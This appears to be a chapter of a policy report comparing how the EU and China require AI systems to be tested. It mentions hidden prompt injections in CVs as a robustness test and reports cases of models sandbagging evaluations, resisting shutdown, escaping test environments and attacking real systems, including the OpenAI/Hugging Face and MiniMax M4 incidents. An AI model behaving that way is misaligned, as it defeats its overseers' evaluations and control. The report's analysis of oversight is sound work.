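The dispute is therefore mostly about fixed tests and pass marks, which go out of date. The disclosures on an audit card stay relevant much longer, and there is little reason to wait for a board before requiring them. A rule requiring evaluators to state their access, time, funding and expiry conditions would have made sense for GPT-3.5 and would still make sense for a model released next year. Regulators could use these disclosures to judge which test results deserve more weight, though not to determine which models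 are safe.

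## What testing does the European Union require?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains two sets of testing duties. One covers "high-risk" systems, such as tools that rank job applicants, and will apply from December 2027 at the earliest, sixteen months later than lawmakers first planned. The other covers the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind well-known chatbots. It has applied since August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could enforce it only from August 2026. Under both, the company that makes the AI does most of the testing and sets most of the standards it must meet.

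### What makers of high-risk systems have to test

High-risk systems are either AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices, or AI put to listed uses in eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment, credit and policing. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the latest changes marked, gives the current wording. Three of the Act's articles matter most for testing.

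Article 9 requires a risk management process in which the provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, takes steps to reduce them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Before selling the system, the provider must test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose, so the provider has to choose its pass mark before it sees the results.

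Article 10 requires the provider to check its data for biases that could harm people's safety or rights, or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and to take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. This duty is broader than New York's bias audits because, in employment, EU law prohibits discrimination based on age, disability, religion and sexual orientation as well as sex and ethnic origin.

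Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A robust system keeps working despite errors or unexpected inputs, and a secure one resists inputs designed to fool it. The provider has to state the system's accuracy figures in the instructions for use.

None of these articles specifies a metric or a score. Article 15 directs the Commission to encourage work on benchmarks, which suggests that lawmakers knew good ones were missing.

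### One hiring tool, step by step

Suppose a start-up launches a tool in early 2028 that uses a larger company's language model to read CVs and rank applicants. The start-up must first work out whether the tool is high-risk. Providers can exempt a system on the list of high-risk uses if it does only minor work, such as a narrow procedural task, though they must document their reasoning and register the system. A system that profiles people can't be exempted, and ranking applicants from their CVs is profiling. Giving the tool's score less weight would not change this, although an employer in New York can avoid the audit rules that way.

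Next, the start-up chooses a metric and a threshold. It might decide that it wants 95% confidence that the impact ratio for women is above 0.8. It then runs the tool on 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the tool shortlists 200 of the men and 180 of the women. The measured ratio is 0.18/0.20 = 0.9, but some of that could be luck. The lowest ratio consistent with the result, at 95% confidence, is:

0.9 × e^(−1.645 × √(0.80/200 + 0.82/180)) ≈ 0.77

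The terms under the square root measure how much chance could have affected each selection rate, and 1.645 is the usual multiplier for a one-sided test. The tool does not meet the start-up's own threshold. With twice as many applicants and the same selection rates, the lower bound would rise to 0.81 and the tool would pass. A rival could set its threshold at 0.7, or compare error rates instead, and could also comply if it can defend that choice as appropriate for hiring.

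To run the same test for ethnic groups, the start-up needs to know applicants' ethnicity, which EU privacy law normally restricts companies from using. The July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), rewrote and widened an exception to this restriction. Providers of high-risk systems may use such data to detect and correct bias if synthetic or anonymised data would not work. They must keep the data secure, share it with nobody, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The change removes one obstacle for auditors, but applicants can still decline to state their ethnicity.

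The start-up also has to test robustness and security. An applicant could hide an instruction in white text in a CV to make the model rank that CV first, so the start-up might plant such instructions in a few hundred CVs and count how often the ranking changes. The start-up may need help from the company that trained the model. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the start-up needs to comply, and the 2026 amendment made breaches of this duty subject to fines.

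The start-up then carries out a conformity assessment, in which a provider shows that a product meets the legal requirements before selling it. For a hiring tool, this means "internal control", which involves no outsider. The start-up checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that it built the tool as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the product, and registers it in an EU database.

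Most of that database is public, and entries for hiring tools include the instructions for use, so employers and applicants will be able to read the accuracy figures. The instructions must also give the tool's performance for particular groups, but only "when appropriate". The full test reports stay with the company unless an authority asks for them.

If the start-up later moves the tool to a new language model, it will probably have to repeat the assessment, because the Act requires a new one after a substantial modification. This is a sensible way to keep audits from going out of date, although the provider makes the first judgement about what counts as substantial.

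An employer that buys the tool must follow the instructions, assign someone competent to oversee it, and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system. It does not have to commission a bias audit. The duty to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it applies mainly to public bodies, providers of public services, and certain lenders and insurers.

The EU requires much more testing than New York but much less independent checking. The provider chooses the formula and decides most of what to publish, but a national authority can demand the documents and order the tool off the market. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For small companies the limit is the lower of the two, so a start-up with a turnover of €5 million would face at most €150,000.

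### When an outsider has to check

A notified body is an outside organisation that a member state has authorised to carry out conformity assessments. It reviews the provider's quality management and documentation, can examine the training and test data, and can run its own tests if the provider's are not good enough. Among the listed high-risk uses, the European Union currently provides for notified bodies only in biometrics, which covers remote identification, emotion recognition, and sorting people into categories by physical traits.

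Even there, providers can sometimes choose between internal control and a notified body, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43*, an online copy of the rules on conformity assessment. Only a provider that has fully applied the relevant European standards has this choice. If the standards do not exist yet, or the provider has followed only part of them, the provider must use a notified body.

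AI in a regulated product goes through that product's existing assessment procedure. The maker of software that looks for tumours in scans would usually go to a notified body for medical devices, which would check the software against the AI Act's requirements as part of the same assessment. Bodies that already assess regulated products must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

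Nobody outside the company has to examine a tool that ranks job applicants, marks exams or scores borrowers before it goes on sale. The Commission could change this without a new law. *Article 43*, as reproduced online by Mishcon de Reya, lets it extend the notified-body procedure to the other seven areas. The Commission would have to consider how well internal control was working and whether there were enough notified bodies. It will have little evidence on the first point until the duties have applied for a while.

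### How standards turn legal duties into tests

The requirement for an "appropriate level of accuracy" does not specify what a tester should measure. The EU fills such gaps with harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the European Commission requests. CEN and CENELEC, two standards organisations made up of national bodies, write them through a joint AI committee called JTC 21. The Commission then checks that a finished standard reflects the law and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

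Once a standard is cited, a provider that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume it has met the duties the standard covers unless there is evidence otherwise. Standards remain voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow them has to show by other means that it complies with the law. A good standard on bias could tell the start-up which ratios to calculate, how many applicants it needs and what to do about missing data.

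The first of these standards, EN 18286, is now in force. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. The Commission's citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard covers quality management, so it can help the start-up decide who runs its tests, who signs off the results and how to keep records. Like the international certificates for AI management, it deals with a company's procedures, and it does not settle which measure of bias to use.

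Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, lists 18 documents that JTC 21 had published by July 2026 and 35 it was still developing. The table shows the documents closest to the Act's duties. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

| Subject | Standard | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft |
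| Bias | prEN 18283 | Draft |
| Quality and governance of datasets | prEN 18284 | Draft |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229, in three parts | Draft |
| Accuracy of computer vision | prEN 18281 | Draft |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Draft |

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft on the duty in Article 9, went to national bodies for comment in May 2026. For tools that read text, such as CV screeners, the closest draft on accuracy is the international ISO/IEC 23282. The drafts that matter most for testing were therefore all unfinished a month before the high-risk duties were originally due to start.

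### Why the standards are late

The Commission asked for standards in May 2023, before the Act was law, and wanted them by April 2025. It later extended the deadline to August 2026, according to a timeline from the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states. The high-risk duties were due to begin that same month, so companies would have had no time to apply the standards beforehand, even if they had arrived by the deadline.

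A post on the Substack blog adamleonsmith attributes the delay partly to the scale of the work and the standards bodies' limited resources. JTC 21 is also one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory, which slows agreement. The post adds that the Commission requested standards in areas with "no existing state of the art", which is consistent with the conflicting results from tests of language models for bias.

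ANEC, which represents consumers in European standard-setting and takes part in the AI work, is more critical. In its reply to a Commission consultation, ANEC (2025) accepted that the subject was technically complex, but also blamed inefficient management, poor understanding of how to draft standards, and "obfuscation". It gave no examples, so outsiders cannot easily judge how much these problems contributed.

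In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted a faster procedure, which their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes as exceptional and temporary. National bodies normally comment on a draft and later vote formally on it. Under the new procedure, a draft that gets a positive response at the comment stage skips the vote, and the committee deals with any comments in the next version. This saves months, but a standard could gain legal force before the committee has addressed objections to it.

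The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry into how the Commission ensures transparency and inclusiveness in AI standards. After the Commission replied in February 2026, the Ombudsman wrote that the answers had clarified the Commission's role but that important issues remained (European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*).

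If standards remain delayed or prove inadequate, the Commission can adopt "common specifications", technical rules that it writes itself and that carry the same presumption of conformity. This would avoid the committee's need for consensus, but the Commission's staff would still have to choose between the same competing measures of bias. The Commission can also issue guidelines, which are quicker but give companies less legal protection. It has drafted guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

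A late standard can also change who assesses a product. According to the same Substack post, makers of wireless devices faced new cybersecurity duties before there was a standard for meeting them. Nearly all had to plan for costly assessments by notified bodies until the standard arrived in 2025. Under the AI Act, biometrics companies could face the same problem, while the hiring start-up would assess itself with or without a standard.

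### The 2026 delay

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk duties. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June. The final text appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, less than a week before the original deadline.

| Type of high-risk system | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
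| Listed uses, such as hiring, credit and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission had wanted the rules to apply once standards were available, and by these new dates at the latest. Lawmakers instead made the dates fixed, so the start-up will have to comply in December 2027 even if the bias standard is still a draft, unless the EU passes another amendment.

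According to the amendment's preamble, the rules were delayed because standards, guidance and national authorities were late, and starting on time would have raised costs unjustifiably. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Niestadt (2026) cites a Commission estimate that the new timeline would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment, so nobody has weighed those savings against the harm that earlier testing might have prevented. Hogan Lovells' *EU legislators agree to delay for high-risk AI rules* (2026) adds that the EU was under considerable geopolitical pressure to ease its digital rules.

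Industry groups mostly welcomed a delay, and some wanted a longer one. Connect Europe and the GSMA, which represent telecoms companies, asked for the duties to start one year after the standards were in place. The consumer organisation BEUC objected to the postponement, and non-governmental groups that replied to the Commission's consultation disputed the need for it.

ANEC argued most directly against waiting for standards, saying that they are voluntary and so cannot be a precondition for legal duties. It added that the risks already exist and that companies are used to following rules while the standards are still being developed. It also warned that a delay would signal that slow technical work can stall a law.

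ANEC is right about the law, and the hiring example shows that a company can choose a metric and test against it without a standard. Its case is weaker on enforcement, because each provider would have designed its own test and national authorities would have had to judge them one by one. Many authorities were not ready. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for supervision, although the deadline had been August 2025.

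The amendment also clarified an exemption that could last longer than the delay. A provider that sells a high-risk system before the duties begin can keep selling the same model without complying, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A start-up that launched its hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore avoid the tests for years. Software companies rarely go long without changing a product, which limits the advantage, but the rule still gives them a reason to launch early and to describe later changes as minor. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

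### What developers of the largest models have to do

The Act's second set of duties covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in several US state laws. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

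Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing (red-teaming). The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. However, the standardised protocols that Article 55 requires do not exist for most dangerous abilities.

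The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories agree to examine four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

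The chapter addresses several weaknesses of current tests. A company has to put enough effort into drawing out a model's capabilities to match what a realistic attacker could do, and to reduce the chance that the model underperforms on purpose. It must also send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials can see what the model did as well as its score.

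The Code sets no common pass mark. Each company defines its own risk tiers, usually by what a model can do, and explains why it considers a tier acceptable. One developer might set its limit at a model that gives novices significant help with a biological weapon, while another might set it at a model that helps trained biologists. The AI Office can challenge either choice, but it has no agreed scale for judging them.

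### The rule on outside evaluators

Signatories must also use independent external evaluators for each systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. The evaluators need relevant expertise and good information security, and signatories must give them adequate access, information and time. Signatories may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission, which helps keep the test questions secret. These requirements improve on past practice, since few of the earlier evaluation reports in Staufer and colleagues' sample mentioned access or resources.

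There are two exceptions. The first covers a model that is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one the company already has good reason to consider safe. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks. This is stricter than the comparison Meta made for its coding model, because the Code limits which older models a company can use for comparison. A developer releasing its most capable model yet should rarely be able to use this exception.

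The second exception applies if a company cannot find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception may matter more than the first, because skilled evaluators are scarce and the company decides who is qualified. The company also chooses which evaluators to hire, so they still depend partly on its goodwill.

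By August 2025 more than two dozen companies had signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty. A company that does not sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the AI Office another adequate way of doing so.

Signing the Code offers less protection than following a harmonised standard. The European Union states in the preamble to the 2026 amendment that codes of practice "have limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. A signatory can cite the Code as evidence that it complies, but the AI Office can disagree.

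### What the AI Office can do, and what it has done

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

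The AI Office can evaluate a model only if the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It can hire outside experts and request access to the model through its programming interface or, if necessary, its source code. Officials could then check a developer's results without relying on an evaluator the developer chose.

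Its capacity is limited, however. The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The 2026 amendment calls for adequate resources but does not fix an amount. It also adds to the AI Office's work by putting it in charge of many applications that model developers build on their own models. If Google sold a CV-ranking tool based on Gemini, the AI Office would supervise it, but a national authority would supervise the start-up's tool even if it also ran on Gemini.

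The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler's firm, which represents model providers, found the office very cooperative before August. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

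An incident just before the powers took effect showed why such channels matter. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament as one of its members, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

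*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent incidents: how many there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have changed their risk assessments and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

These requests are the mildest of the AI Office's tools. In an open letter in November, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and called on the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. The AI Office already has the legal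 power to do much of this, so it mainly lacks staff and reliable tests.

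## What testing does China require?

Before a company can offer a chatbot to the public in mainland China, it must test the chatbot against a list of 31 risks, send the results to the government, and let officials question the model. China's national standard requires at least 90% of the sampled answers to contain none of the listed risks, whereas the EU lets each provider choose its own pass mark. Most of the risks concern what a model writes, especially about politics, and hardly any concern what it could help someone do.

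### Which services need approval

The legal basis is the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They do not cover research and business tools that the public cannot use. An early draft would have made every provider of a public service apply for a security assessment. The final version limits this requirement to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", according to the Library of Congress (2023).

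Officials interpret that phrase broadly. Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous article based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024, reports that it generally covers all public chatbots and image generators, and perhaps some products meant only for businesses. Foreign companies have to file too. In November 2026 Apple completed a filing to offer Apple Intelligence on tablets and laptops, according to a headline listed with Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). But an employer's in-house tool for ranking CVs would probably not need a filing in China, although both New York and the EU regulate such tools.

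An app that only calls a model someone else has already filed goes through a lighter procedure, registration with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. By 31 October 2026, companies had completed 1,245 filings and 955 registrations, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Every app must display the name of the model it uses and its filing or registration number, so users can at least check that the model went through the process.

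### How a filing works

A company with a new public chatbot usually goes through two procedures. The first, algorithm registration, dates from 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms and is largely a formality. The second, which lawyers call the large model filing, takes much more work. The company submits a report on its own safety assessment, its user agreement, its rules for the people who label training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.

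It also creates test accounts for the CAC's provincial office, which officials, or agencies working for them, use to try out the model. If they are not satisfied, the company adjusts the model and they test it again, sometimes over several rounds. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, since it can always change the model and try again, but some companies may keep repeating this process for a long time.

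The regulators do not publish their questions. The lawyers agreed that political content came first but gave conflicting accounts of who ran the tests. They also said that the procedure kept changing. Their accounts are more than two years old, so some details have probably changed since.

Scholars have disagreed about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many companies only had to register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote that regulators treated the process more like licensing, because they withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. For public chatbots, the repeated rounds of testing support Sheehan's view. The requirements were also a burden at first. Sheehan (2026) recounts in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* that some companies waited several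 months for an answer, and others gave up on generative AI and moved to industrial applications.

### The 31 risks

The detailed requirements are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped draft the standard, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

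An appendix sorts the risks into five groups:

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Content that violates "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion or separatism, promoting terrorism, pornography, harmful falsehoods |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age, occupation or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets |
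| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harming someone's health, defamation, breach of privacy |
| Failures in services with higher safety needs, such as medical information | 2 | Grossly inaccurate answers, answers that are no help to the user |

The requirements are stricter for political and discrimination risks than for the other three groups. A company's bank of test questions must contain at least 50 on each political or discrimination risk and at least 20 on each of the others. The keyword library for filtering content must have at least 10,000 entries, including at least 200 for each political risk and 100 for each type of discrimination. The other three groups have no keyword minimum.

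### What a company has to test

Testing starts before training. A company must sample each source of data, such as a website, a supplier or an open dataset, and check for "illegal and unhealthy" information, meaning any of the 29 risks in the first four groups. If more than 5% of the sample contains such information, the company may not collect anything from that source. A website would fail if 30 of 500 sampled pages, or 6%, contained it. A foreign news site could fail on political content alone. After collecting the data, the company repeats the check and then filters all the data that remains.

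Another appendix describes how to check the filtered data and the finished model:

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risk questions, by hand | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
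| Answers to risk questions, by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The 90% figure is the minimum "qualified rate", the share of sampled outputs that contain none of the 31 risks. The company draws the questions from its own bank, which must contain at least 2,000 questions and be updated every month.

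Without a limit on refusals, a useless model that declined every awkward question could get a high qualified rate, because it would write nothing prohibited. So the company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, as well as gender and health. In a sample of 300 of these questions, the model may refuse at most 15. Western refusal tests for chemistry and biology could use a similar pair of limits.

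The 90% pass mark is less lenient than it may look because it applies to the model's raw output on questions about known risks. In the finished service, the company also has to screen what users type, employ people to monitor quality, and suspend users who keep entering prohibited content. Users should therefore see prohibited content in far fewer than one answer in ten, though the qualified rate does not measure how often they do.

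After an important update, the company has to repeat its own safety assessment. The standard does not define "important", so the company has some discretion, as it does under the EU's rule on substantial modifications.

### What a 90% result means

With 1,000 sampled answers, up to 100 may contain a listed risk. A model with 100 failures passes, and one with 101 does not. The sampling error around a result of exactly 90%, at 95% confidence, is:

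1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.019

The true rate could therefore be from about 88% to 92%. The standard does not account for this uncertainty. To be 95% confident that the true rate was above 90%, a tester could allow only about 84 failures.

The sampling error matters more because companies run the test themselves. Suppose a model's true rate is 89% and the company draws 1,000 questions at random from a very large bank. The model has about a 17% chance of passing the manual check. If the company draws five fresh samples and reports the best, the chance rises to about 60%. Officials who run their own tests might notice, but a difference of one percentage point is hard to detect.

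The average can also hide failures concentrated in a few types of discrimination. If a bank of 2,000 questions has the minimum of 50 on each type, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 on each. A model could fail every question on gender, age, health and ethnicity, about 100 in all, and still pass if it made no other mistakes.

A more basic weakness is that each company writes its own criteria for recognising the 31 risks. Suppose a user asks whether older workers are slower to learn new software, and the model answers that they often are. One company might count this as age discrimination and another as a fair summary of research. Two identical models could then get different scores, even with the same questions and sample size.

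### How a recommended standard becomes compulsory

GB/T marks a recommended standard, which is not legally binding in itself. The appendices on the risks and test methods are also only "for reference", but the 90% minimum is in the main text.

In practice, companies have little choice but to follow the standard, because it supports the filing process and officials can hold back a filing until they are satisfied. The standard grew out of a 2024 technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, under which companies that filed were to assess themselves against the document and submit the report. Chinese companies widely follow such documents when a regulator backs them, whatever their formal status, according to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*.

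Some officials ask for more than the written minimum. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's explanation of the 2024 draft, cites advice from NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services. NetEase reported that provincial offices often demanded higher scores, and it recommended a bank of 5,000 to 10,000 questions and a refusal rate of at least 97%. NetEase has an interest in making the rules sound demanding, but officials who can delay a launch have the power to ask for more.

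Following the Chinese standard brings no presumption of conformity like the EU's, because the regulator can still test the model and ask for changes.

### Precise numbers for a narrow purpose

The Chinese standard is the most concrete numerical scheme among those in the EU, China and the United States, because it specifies what to measure, how many questions to ask and what score is enough. New York and the EU set no pass mark. A small company can work out what the Chinese standard requires, which is hard under the EU's rules while most of the supporting standards remain unfinished. Sheehan also argues that years of meetings over test results gave officials a much better understanding of the technology, and that the rules did not stop Chinese companies from largely catching up with American ones.

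But the scheme mainly measures control of content. Sheehan describes the primary goal of the 2023 rules as keeping AI from producing material that breaches China's controls on information. A government that wanted to suppress criticism could use the same question banks and pass marks, so the precision of the test does not justify its purpose.

Even the nine discrimination risks concern what a model writes. The test would catch a chatbot that insulted older workers, but not one that scored two CVs differently because of the names on them, as long as its explanations sounded neutral. The standard includes neither paired tests nor impact ratios.

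The list covers dangerous capabilities only indirectly. A model that gives instructions for a bomb might fail that question for promoting terrorism or endangering someone's health. No item deals with hacking ability, help with biological weapons, or evading human control. Because the test samples answers to questions, a model that refuses all of them can pass even if it could break into a company's network when given the right tools.

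Bit Wise notes that the draft did not require red-teaming either. The final version requires companies to monitor for malicious inputs and inspect models for hidden backdoors, but its output test still relies on question banks.

### Moves towards testing for frontier risks

The 2024 technical document advised companies to pay attention to the longer-term dangers of deception, self-replication, and misuse for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons. However, it had no concrete tests for them, as a speaker pointed out in *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The draft national standard then dropped the passage.

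These risks have since reappeared in other documents. TC260, the committee responsible for the standard, published the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes growing concern in the framework about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control.

The third version followed on 14 September 2026, under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that deliberately do worse when they detect a test, resist being shut down, or break out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. The last behaviour resembles OpenAI's July incident with Hugging Face. The framework warns that such behaviour makes safety evaluations less reliable, and calls for work on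 shared norms for catastrophic risks.

None of this is binding. In an interview reproduced in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, described the framework as guidance that regulators can use as a yardstick. The 2024 technical document was similarly informal but became a practical requirement. But that document set sample sizes and thresholds that officials could check. Guidance that asks companies to prevent loss of control is much harder to enforce without an agreed test.

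The government may be preparing such tests. On 29 June 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for better systems for AI testing and certification. Trivium China's *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) interprets this as preparation for controlling model releases. Two weeks later, Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026) reported that the authorities had begun building a safety benchmark for large models. The benchmark addresses problems such as data leaks and hallucinations, which are more ordinary than weapons or loss of control. In November, AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of press reports, described plans for standards that would also cover development, but gave no timetable or thresholds.

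For now, most frontier testing depends on companies and researchers. The law professor Zhang Linghan explained in an interview, summarised in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, that Chinese rules on frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming and rely mainly on researchers to behave ethically and report problems to the government in time. China's counterpart to the British and American testing institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, was not set up to test frontier models itself, according to *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025).

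Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* finds that in both China and the United States, the people who know most about testing models often have no power to regulate them, and the officials with that power lack the skills to test. The CAC has both the power and the skills when it comes to political content, but it would need different staff or outside help to judge whether a model can design a pathogen.

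Some companies have gone further than the law requires. In December 2026 the start-up MiniMax announced M4, a model with downloadable weights, and disclosed that in its own tests the model had escaped a restricted environment and attacked the company's infrastructure. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that MiniMax withheld some capabilities from the public version and will offer them only to certain Chinese research institutions. The week before, DeepSeek had published a policy on systemic risk, with stricter conditions for releasing its most advanced models. Ma writes for Global Times, a state newspaper, which has reason to present Chinese companies as responsible. But the M4 findings are specific and unflattering, and show a kind of danger that a test of 1,000 written answers would miss.

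### Evidence on compliance

Many companies take part, with completed filings rising from 190 in August 2024 to 1,245 in October 2026. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so the figures don't show how many models failed at first or how many companies never applied. In May 2024 the Chinese news site 36Kr counted about 305 models in the country and found that around 45% had filed. Sixty of the models came from academic institutions that may never have planned a public launch, so the missing filings are as hard to interpret as the missing audit reports in New York.

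It is also unclear how thorough the tests are as the number of filings grows. A lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was already struggling with the volume and was considering limiting full tests to riskier models. Sheehan reports that enforcement has since become more streamlined, which could be because regulators are more skilled, the checks are lighter, or both.

Companies run the standard's tests themselves. They may hire an outside agency, but industry insiders told Bit Wise in 2024 that almost nobody had. Some documents are also easy to fake. An anonymous technology worker in Beijing argued that a company could train on prohibited data and conceal it, and several lawyers considered the rules on tracing data sources hard to enforce. CSET's translators are also unsure how enforceable the stricter parts of the final standard are, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release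 new versions quickly. The regulator's own tests partly check a model's answers, but not the data it was trained on.

Outsiders can see few test results, because companies send their filing reports to the regulator and have no duty to publish them. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released between 2021 and September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them (3.6%), and for only nine at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The other models may still have been tested, but without published scores researchers cannot compare them or find out whether models that passed comfortably behaved any better in use.

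Publicly known enforcement mostly concerns duties other than testing. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified in 2026, driven by the requirement to label AI-generated content and by new rules for particular sectors. Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, names the video editor Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI among the apps the CAC sanctioned over labels. Anyone who opens an app can see that a label is missing, but they would have to run the test to discover a qualified rate of 88%.

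## What testing does the US federal government require?

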